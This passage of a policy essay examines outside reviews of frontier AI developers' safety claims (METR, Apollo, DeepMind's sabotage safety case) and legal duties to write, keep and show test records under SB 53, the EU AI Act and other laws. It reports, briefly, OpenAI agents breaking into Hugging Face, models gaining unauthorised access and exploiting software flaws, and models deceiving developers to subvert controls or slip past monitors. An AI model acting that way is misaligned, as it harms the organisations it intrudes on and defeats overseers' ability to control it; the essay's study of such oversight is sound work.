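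The reviewers did their most important work on the first step, where DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging their companies, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. DeepMind labelled its evidence for this "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found neither in the paper. They then looked for cases of people doing great damage without stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code and lost over $460 million in 45 minutes.

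Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion financial threshold for severe harm, but CrowdStrike's was above it. That one counterexample is enough to show that a single change that passed ordinary controls can do severe damage. Because it was an accident, we can't use it to estimate how often a deliberate attempt would get past those controls.

The reviewers also couldn't tell exactly what DeepMind was claiming. The paper did not define "severe harm", so they had to supply their own definition. It said that the case covered internal deployment, which might mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It gave no date or event after which the case would stop being valid, although the argument relied on the model lacking certain abilities and the company was working to give some of them to later models. The reviewers could not establish whether anyone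 had used the safety case in deciding to release the model. If nobody did, the case is evidence that DeepMind did some research, but not that the research affected a decision about safety.

The review used no non-public records, so it would not reach even AAL-1. It still put the central premise in serious doubt because DeepMind had explained its reasoning clearly enough for outsiders to challenge, and the reviewers praise DeepMind for this. They could not have found an incorrect test log or a missing failed run this way. They also tried to formally weigh how strongly the test results supported each claim, and report that this sharpened their thinking but that its outputs were of little direct use.

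### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has had much better access at Anthropic. For its first review, in October 2025, METR received the unredacted risk report and a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team, sent the company written questions and interviewed key employees. METR agreed with the report's assessment of the risk. For its March 2026 review of the report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) again worked from a fuller text than the public one. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed five passages from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions.

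In a review published in May 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research in any field. But it rejected Anthropic's argument for that conclusion. Some of Anthropic's evidence came from a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) objected that the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and people are known to answer such surveys unreliably. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. It agreed because of what had come to light since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

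Someone who heard only that METR agreed would think the report had passed. METR made this misunderstanding less likely by publishing two versions of its review and telling readers to start with the original. The original reviewed the report as METR first received it, and the other version anticipated Anthropic's corrections. The miscounted answer was a small error, but probably only someone with access to the individual answers would find it.

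The longest of these investigations ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, when METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they had data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but this estimate was also very uncertain. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees reported being around twelve times as productive with the best internal model. Inside access helped METR judge the quality of this evidence, and it gave the figure very little weight because people had answered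 quickly and an individual's speed is not the company's speed.

The public can check almost none of this. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed much of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of the report, acknowledges that readers must rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regrets that the missing material includes the analysis of what might slow progress. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose how far they depended on redacted material, and it added a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

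Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would provide "a roadmap for others to go faster". Anthropic could still show the redacted details to a second team of reviewers, who could say whether they interpret the evidence as METR did. This would be especially useful because METR reports that its researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to fit the evidence together.

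### METR at OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident

METR had far less time to study the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR's Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another nonprofit, who was on contract to METR. They wanted to understand for themselves how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together, so they depended on the traces the agents had left in OpenAI's systems, mostly from 7 to 13 July.

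METR opened its report by stating that, apart from omissions noted in the text, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. Such statements are useful because METR also publishes unfavourable ones, as it did about Anthropic in November. They let readers distinguish a report with a few harmless cuts from one missing its main evidence.

Investigators can use records of that week to describe what the agents did and suggest why, but not to determine how often OpenAI's agents do such things. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, alleges that this was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". Even if the true number is much smaller, we can learn little from a sound account of one incident about the others, or about whether OpenAI has fixed the cause.

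METR and Redwood also each sent one researcher to carry out a pilot review of OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, from 21 July to 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. They were escorted on site and had to use OpenAI devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and this time the reviewers had no right to independently disclose any redactions.

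OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had since patched every weakness they found in its production safeguards. The reviewers had not verified this. Their report is therefore good evidence that somebody tested the monitoring system, but the public has only OpenAI's word that the system is now safer.

### Who pays and who chooses

A review proves less when the reviewer isn't independent, because a reviewer who fears the consequences of an adverse finding may look less hard or write more gently. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors that earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. They recommend that lead auditors own no shares in the companies they audit, that payment never depend on the result, and that people wait before moving between an auditor and its client. Financial rules often treat a client as a threat to independence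 once it supplies 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. Because there are so few frontier developers, a single client could easily exceed that share of an AI auditor's fees. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors without routing the money through the audited company.

METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, and its work on Opus 5.5 was unpaid. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but a reviewer that takes no money from a developer still depends on the developer for future access. Brundage and colleagues make the same point about auditors whose pay doesn't depend on the result.

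For now, developers choose their own reviewers. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body, can request an outside review of the August 2026 Risk Report, but thezvi points out that it had not done so. If the Trust picked the reviewer, at least the executives whose work was under review would not make the choice.

Few organizations are candidates for this kind of review. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, attacked the monitoring systems of both Anthropic and OpenAI, and tested new models from both companies before release. If METR tends to miss a certain kind of problem, most of the deepest reviews to date may have missed it too. Developers also have reason to be careful about which reviewers they let in. METR disclosed in August that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public infrastructure, though it believes they reached nothing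 sensitive.

### Working inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. The negotiations that followed were largely about what the evaluators could publish. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over this because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A later Reuters story, carried by NDTV as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, explains that the issue is hard to settle because a reviewer may need information that the company regards as crucial intellectual property to judge a model's risks.

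A developer has less influence over a review if it can only limit which evidence is published than if it can change the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company received a private report and could decide which of its non-public evidence METR could disclose, but none had editorial control. METR reported that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

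Anthropic responded to the dispute days after the first Reuters report by announcing a system with three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission, subject to redactions they may publicly challenge. Only METR is in the highest tier. Six of its employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, though it can require narrowly defined redactions. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that the company encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks.

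Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom bank regulators station permanently inside large banks. The comparison fits METR's access but not its authority, since a regulator appoints those examiners and Anthropic chose METR. Customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture remain off limits. Without customer data, METR will struggle to check how safeguards perform in real use, and the system card's claims about a filter depend on that performance.

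McCandlish described the heavily redacted November report as separate work that had begun well before this arrangement. It's unclear whether the new terms would have let METR publish more of its evidence. The causes of a research speed-up don't obviously fall into any of the protected categories Anthropic has named, but some might count as details of architecture.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November and presented them as part of its commitments under the White House accord. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to check whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and may not tell the public its results for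 models that OpenAI only uses internally. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. thezvi thinks the Goodfire agreement looks a lot like contract work, and relays a report that OpenAI had earlier considered buying the company for over $5 billion.

He welcomes the agreements but points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps to its own safety practices and commitments. By Brundage and colleagues' definition, OpenAI has therefore commissioned several evaluations and, from Apollo, some verification, but no audit.

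Access to staff is also much narrower than Altman's promise implied. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo may speak freely only with people OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

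Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also lets the company withhold confirmation of something true and embarrassing. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report that and explain how it limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

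OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, all of whom had been closely involved with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, regard the November terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors bargain for small improvements in access during the week of the dismissal, and asking colleagues why this was necessary after such a public promise. According to thezvi, the ostensible reason for the dismissals was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside collaboration on safety. He takes no position on whether they were justified, but thinks they may discourage others from speaking to reviewers. That could happen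 even if OpenAI was in the right, because employees who are unsure what they may share will tend to share less than they are allowed to.

### Full access to documents the developer chose

A developer might give a reviewer unredacted documents, set no deadline and let the reviewer publish freely. The only restriction would be that the developer's staff chose the documents.

The reviewer could still seriously weaken a bad claim. METR found a miscounted survey answer in material from Anthropic, and the DeepMind reviewers undermined a central premise using a paper the company itself had published. Confirming a claim is harder, and depends on what the claim says. If the developer writes that its filter refused 490 of 500 requests on a certain day, the transcripts and fingerprints in the folder may be enough to confirm this. If it writes that the filter has never done worse, the folder can't confirm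 the claim, because a worse result might be in a document that isn't there.

Say that the developer has run 40 tests of its filter and four went badly. A reviewer who reads the 36 good ones from beginning to end will learn nothing about the other four. Now suppose that the reviewer instead gets a complete list of the 40 and picks ten at random. With *N* tests, *b* of them bad, and *k* picked, the chance of finding at least one bad test is

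1 − C(*N* − *b*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. Here it comes to about 70%. Ten tests that the reviewer chose are better evidence than 36 that the developer chose.

The OpenAI agreements contain both situations. Apollo is to check the claim, among others, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. OpenAI will give it selected models, relevant training data, and behaviour that OpenAI's monitors have flagged. The flagged behaviour would not include attempts that the monitors missed, so Apollo will have to find any by examining the monitors or running its own tests. METR's assignment covers only one training run, but it can sample that run's records and set its own priorities. METR may therefore reach a better-supported conclusion than Apollo, though about a much smaller question.

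Randomly sampling a developer's tests works only if the list of tests is complete, and the developer writes that list. Brundage and colleagues suggest ways to check it, at least for the highest levels of assurance. An auditor can account for the company's computing power and ask how any unexplained part of it was used, compare public documents with private ones, and offer employees a protected way to report what is missing. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do. Asking employees is probably the easiest of these checks, since someone who worked on a test with bad results could mention it if it was left off the list. But if the developer chooses which employees the reviewer may meet, it is again selecting the evidence the reviewer sees.

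Records can be missing even when nobody has hidden them. During Anthropic's eleven-month gap, the alert log was also off, so even an honest company would have handed over incomplete records. More documents of the same kind would not have helped a reviewer, but comparing two different records might have, because the contractor platforms were busy throughout the gap while their filters raised no alerts.

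## What the law requires developers to write, keep and show

Outside reviewers can only sample tests that the developer has kept, and they can't force a developer to keep them, but legislators can. Legislators can impose four different duties. For the filter that refused 98% of 500 hazardous requests, a duty to write would make the developer put this result in a document, and a duty to keep would make it store the 500 transcripts. A duty to show would let an authority demand the transcripts, and a duty of audit would make the developer let an outside party compare them with what it wrote. American lawmakers have mostly imposed the duty to write, so a developer can obey the law in California without having any evidence that would let someone check the 98% figure.

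The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the oldest of the laws. Articles 51 to 55 cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the potential to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The safety and security chapter of a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers one way to comply. The first of the US laws was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026. California added two laws about auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, in September 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. DLA Piper (2026) finds the New York and Illinois acts very similar to SB 53, except that only Illinois requires audits, and sees an emerging national standard in them.

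### Which developers the laws cover

All these laws use computing power as a rough stand-in for danger. Article 51 of the AI Act presumes systemic risk once a developer has used more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model. The three states set their threshold at 10²⁶. A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each fragment of text and *D* is the number of fragments it trains on. A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion fragments would take about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, enough for the European rules but not the American ones. With a trillion parameters and 20 trillion fragments, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁶ and both apply. SB 53 also counts the computing power for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can cross the line after the main training run has ended.

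A European provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may designate a smaller model that it considers equally dangerous. The AI Act has no revenue threshold for these duties, though the code allows small and medium-sized firms simpler ways to comply.

In the American states, a developer's duties depend on its revenue. SB 53 defines a "large frontier developer" as a company that, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. At release, a smaller company that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations only has to publish a short report with its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the supported languages, the kinds of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions. The report doesn't have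 to mention safety tests. The company must also report critical incidents, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. However, the section on civil penalties covers only large developers, so the state cannot use it to fine a smaller company for making such statements.

The legislature wanted to avoid burdening companies behind the frontier, but acknowledged in the same text that these companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future. A revenue test can miss a well-funded laboratory that trains a very capable model before it has anything to sell. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions. It must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. This is hard now because developers seldom publish exact figures for computing power.

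| Law | On whom | Write | Keep | Show to an authority | Audit | From | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of models with systemic risk | Technical documentation, including test results | An up-to-date version | Documentation on request; serious incidents | No routine audit, but the Commission may evaluate a model | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
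| EU code, safety chapter | Providers that sign | Framework and a report on each model | Descriptions of tests and safeguards, for 10 years | Framework and model reports | Outside evaluation, with exceptions | August 2025 | None of its own |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers; most duties only above $500 million | Framework and transparency reports | Whatever the developer redacts, for 5 years | Summaries of risk from internal use; incidents within 15 days | None | January 2026 | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
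| California SB 813 | Auditors that seek state designation | Annual report on their methods | Whatever they redact, for 5 years | The annual report | Voluntary for developers | January 2027 | Loss of designation |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors of compliance with state law | Audit report | Reports and supporting documents, for 10 years | Registration details | Voluntary for developers | Registration compulsory from January 2029 | Removal from the register and referral for enforcement |
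| New York RAISE Act | Much as in California | Framework and transparency reports | Much as in California | Risk summaries; incidents within 72 hours | None | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much as in California | Framework and transparency reports | Whatever the developer redacts, for 5 years | Risk summaries; incidents within 72 hours | Yearly and independent | Audits from January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

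For a company with $20 billion in revenue, a 3% penalty is $600 million, while California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, or 0.005% of revenue. Late amendments to SB 53 cut that maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

### A duty to write, and to follow what you wrote

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its mitigations, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the risk that a model used inside the company might get around oversight. When it releases a model, it must also publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outsiders were involved. It can include these in a system card. The law defines catastrophic risk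 narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident involving weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes committed without human oversight, or escape from control.

SB 53 lets each developer set its own thresholds. A developer may require its filter to stop 99% of hazardous requests, or 90%, or may give no number. Once it publishes its framework, it must comply with it. A company that ignores its own policy now risks a fine as well as bad publicity, which was the main risk before SB 53. It can still change the policy, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

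John Bailey defends this approach in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), arguing that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. But a company with a vague framework has less to comply with than one that made precise promises. SaferAI found that most companies said only that they "may consider" steps such as a pause. That finding matters more now, because it is hard to show that a company has broken such a promise.

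The European documentation is less public but more detailed. Article 53 and Annex XI require a provider to describe how it trained and tested its model, including its evaluation strategies, the results and any adversarial testing. The provider must give this description to the Commission's AI Office on request. A provider that signs the code must also send the office a framework and, normally by the time a model goes on the market, a report that explains why the remaining risk is acceptable. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If ten of 500 transcripts show failures, five random samples have only about a 10% chance of including at least one of them, but the office can ask for many more samples.

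### The missing duty to keep test records

SB 53's redaction provisions are the closest it comes to a record-keeping rule. A developer may remove passages from a published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the same five-year rule in Illinois.

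SB 53 requires a developer to keep the text it redacts, but not the evidence behind that text. If a developer publishes the 98% figure for its filter without redacting anything, the law does not require it to keep the transcripts. If it adds a sentence about the ten failures and redacts that sentence, it must keep the sentence but may still delete the conversations in which the filter failed.

Earlier bills would have required more. SB 1047, which the California Legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have required developers to keep an unredacted copy of an outside auditor's report for as long as the model was available plus five years, and to show it to the attorney general on request. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that required developers to record their tests in enough detail for others to replicate them. The amended act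 follows the text of California's enacted law, SB 53, much more closely.

The European code is stricter. Signatories must keep descriptions of their evaluations, results and safeguards, and an account of key decisions, for at least ten years after a model goes on the market. They don't have to gather these records in one place until the AI Office asks for them. Requiring descriptions of tests is still weaker than requiring the raw logs, but a signatory that had deleted its logs would struggle to supply extra samples.

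California also requires auditors to keep their reports and supporting documentation for at least ten years, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. An auditor who copied the 500 transcripts might therefore still have them long after the developer had lawfully deleted its copies.

Under the general rules of litigation, a company that reasonably expects a lawsuit in US federal court must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic records. If it destroys them to keep them from the other side, a judge can impose severe sanctions. The duty doesn't cover logs that the company routinely deleted before it had reason to expect a lawsuit.

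### What authorities get to see

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. In Illinois the ordinary deadline for reporting an incident is 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), and the report also goes to the attorney general.

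SB 53 requires developers to report only four kinds of incident: theft of or tampering with model weights that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during tests designed to elicit it doesn't count. The law did not require Anthropic to report the eleven-month gap in its filters to the state, because nobody is known to have been harmed and a stray setting caused the gap, not a deceptive model.

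Whether the state law covers the Hugging Face break-in is less clear. The agents harmed a company, but without any reported injury or a billion-dollar loss, the state would have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI in the way the last category describes. The European code fits such an attack better, because it requires signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models within five days. KQED reports that OpenAI said it communicated with law enforcement and other authorities about the break-in. KQED also notes that only OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly disclosed containment failures, though other developers may have had them too.

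Article 91 also lets the European Commission demand documentation and further information, including information the developer did not expect to be asked for. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. A provider that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request can be fined. The Commission has held these powers only since 2 August 2026, so there is little precedent for how strictly it will treat a missing test log. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

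### Audits in Illinois and auditors in California

Illinois's frontier AI safety act requires each large developer to hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the act's framework requirements. This duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes detailed requirements for the auditor's competence, conflicts of interest and publication of the report. The audit can show whether the developer did the work it promised, but not whether it promised enough or how much safer the work made people.

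California regulates AI auditors but does not require developers to hire them. SB 813, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), rules out any reading that would require a developer to undergo an audit to operate in the state, although the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests otherwise. The law creates a class of state-designated auditors called independent verification organizations. The companies they assess may pay them reasonable market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result.

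AB 1405 covers anyone who audits AI for compliance with state law. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may offer these audits without registering from 2029 onward, and auditors may not negotiate for a job with the company they are auditing. Their reports must cover the audit's limitations, any deficiencies and how to remedy them, and include a signed and dated statement that the audit followed the law. That statement attests only to the audit's procedure and does not guarantee that the model is safe.

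Nine days after signing the two bills, Newsom issued an order that moved the register's opening to 2027. He also asked for expert advice by 16 November 2026 on placing designated auditors inside frontier companies, independently verifying frameworks and risk assessments, and extending incident reports to loss-of-control events. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047 and SB 53, had said in February that audit requirements could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

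These requirements could change if Congress acts, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that discouraged states from regulating AI, but the order doesn't repeal state laws, so developers still have to comply with SB 53.

### The first year of SB 53

In November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, assessed how California should put SB 53 into practice. Scott Singer was its lead writer. The report describes a bargain in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. According to the report, risks that had been hypothetical became documented during the law's first year, as models exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

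Verification is less developed than documentation. The report concludes that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It treats basic questions as still open, including which companies the law should cover and how detailed a framework must be. One of the report's writers has moved to the Office of Emergency Services and another to Anthropic.

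Soon after the law passed, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state had no systematic way to verify compliance and would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law does protect employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. Developers may not retaliate against them for reporting a serious danger or a violation, and large developers must offer them an anonymous reporting channel. Late amendments left contractors out of these protections.

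In the first public dispute over SB 53, The Midas Project, which monitors companies' safety policies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law with its February 2026 release of GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having "high" capability in cybersecurity. According to The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, that classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment under OpenAI's own framework. The two sides disagreed over whether those safeguards were necessary only if a model could also act with considerable autonomy. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the new model lacked such autonomy, because an earlier, weaker model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous tasks. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

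The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is" (Fortune, 2026). The attorney general's office told Fortune only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

An outsider can't tell from the framework and the system card whether OpenAI followed its own rule. To find out, an investigator would want the results of any autonomy tests run before the release, and a dated note of who decided how to read the clause and why. SB 53 doesn't require developers to keep such a note.

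### When voluntary statements have legal consequences

SB 53 bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and bans large developers from making such statements about whether they have followed their frameworks. The ban covers blog posts and interviews as well as system cards. A statement is exempt if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that reported a result of 98% because its grading software had an obscure bug would probably be safe, but one that never looked at any transcripts might struggle to show that its claim was reasonable. Records from the time are the natural way to prove good faith or reasonableness. American consumer protection law also bans deceptive claims by companies, whatever the size of their models.

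Trump signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It asks the companies to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press and Forbes reported. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and courts cannot enforce it. A company would break no law by failing to appoint an auditor, but it could break SB 53 by falsely claiming that an auditor had approved its management of catastrophic risk.

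Voluntary documents also matter in negligence cases, where an injured person must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. In *The T. J. Hooper*, a 1932 tugboat case that Kierans and colleagues discuss, Judge Learned Hand rejected common practice as a defence because there are "precautions so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

Fifteen years later, Hand turned the comparison between a precaution's cost and the likely loss into a formula. A defendant is negligent if

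*B* < *PL*

where *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of the harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so *P* becomes the reduction in probability. Suppose that a better filter would cost $2 million and cut the chance of a $10 billion disaster from 0.10% to 0.05%. The expected saving is $5 million, so a developer that declined to buy the filter was careless by this test. Courts seldom have such neat numbers, and nobody can yet estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe to a twentieth of a percentage point. But the developer's own test results and risk assessments would be the obvious place to look for an estimate.

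Courts usually treat compliance with a recognised standard or custom as evidence of reasonable care, but not as proof. A developer that followed a respected standard for evaluations, had an outside audit and fixed the problems it found would have a better defence than one that did none of this. SB 813 adopts nearly the same rule for harm caused by AI. An audit under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

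The bill's first version would have given developers much more protection than the final one, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) described as civil immunity for models certified by a private body. A later draft, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have presumed that developers took reasonable care, though an injured person could rebut this. The final wording gives developers less reason to seek a certificate, but also less to gain from a lenient auditor. Mondaq calls the exact meaning of this wording unclear, and no one will know how much an audit helps a developer until courts have applied it.

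A plaintiff can also use these documents against the developer. If a framework requires 99%, it is easier to argue that accepting 98% was careless. Wilson Sonsini explains that Illinois and New York expressly bar private lawsuits under their frontier AI acts, while California has no equally explicit bar. Neither approach obviously prevents an injured person from bringing an ordinary negligence claim and using the published framework as evidence.

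### The case against candid records

Lawyers who expect such claims may advise a developer to write less. OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026, for example, call for written dissents before a training run. If a dissent proves right, a plaintiff's lawyer will have a dated document showing that the company knew of the danger and went ahead. An audit report that lists deficiencies creates the same risk if the developer hasn't fixed them all. The most careful developer may therefore have more incriminating files than a careless rival that nobody warned. Staff who know this may replace "the filter fails on this pathogen" with "further work could improve coverage", which is of little use to a reviewer.

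A developer can also route its most candid work through lawyers and claim legal privilege. This may keep some of the analysis from plaintiffs, but it also hides that analysis from outside reviewers. Even METR's employee-level access at Anthropic excludes legally privileged material.

The problem may be smaller than this suggests. After *The T. J. Hooper*, the careless rival can't defend itself just by showing that it followed common practice, and the research on nuclear operators suggests that good records can lower liability. A written dissent with a sensible written answer is better evidence of care than no record. Federal courts also generally refuse to admit a repair made after an accident as proof of earlier negligence, so a developer can usually improve its filter without the change being used to prove fault.

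These points help a developer that investigated a warning and responded to it, but not one that ignored a clear warning, and plaintiffs ought to be able to use evidence of that. However, nobody knows in advance which warnings will matter, so a cautious lawyer may discourage putting any of them in writing. Developers can most easily follow that advice where the law leaves such records optional, as SB 53 does for test logs and internal disagreements.

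Lawmakers could require developers to keep such records and limit how plaintiffs may use some of them. American aviation law similarly bars the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports from lawsuits for damages, although litigants can still present the facts its investigators gather through other evidence. California has so far protected incident reports and internal risk summaries only from public-records requests, so a plaintiff can still demand the developer's own copies.

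## What documentation costs large and small developers

Cost, like fear of lawsuits, is one reason for developers to keep fewer records. Critics of the frontier laws argue that small companies can't afford the paperwork, and supporters reply that it costs almost nothing. The published estimates don't resolve this disagreement, largely because they cover different things.

### What a developer pays for

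To support the claim that its filter refused 98% of 500 hazardous requests, a developer first has to do the safety work, paying biologists to write the requests and engineers to run them. It then has to record that work by saving the transcripts, noting the versions of the model and filter, and writing up the ten failures. If outsiders check the claim, someone has to host them, answer their questions and set up secure access. Lawyers and security staff have to decide which secrets to redact. The release may have to wait until all these people have finished.

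Suppose a safety test costs $300,000 and documenting it well costs another $15,000. If a law requires both, a company that would have run the test anyway pays an extra $15,000, while a company that would have skipped it pays $315,000. Both figures are correct, so supporters of the law can honestly cite the lower one while opponents cite the higher.

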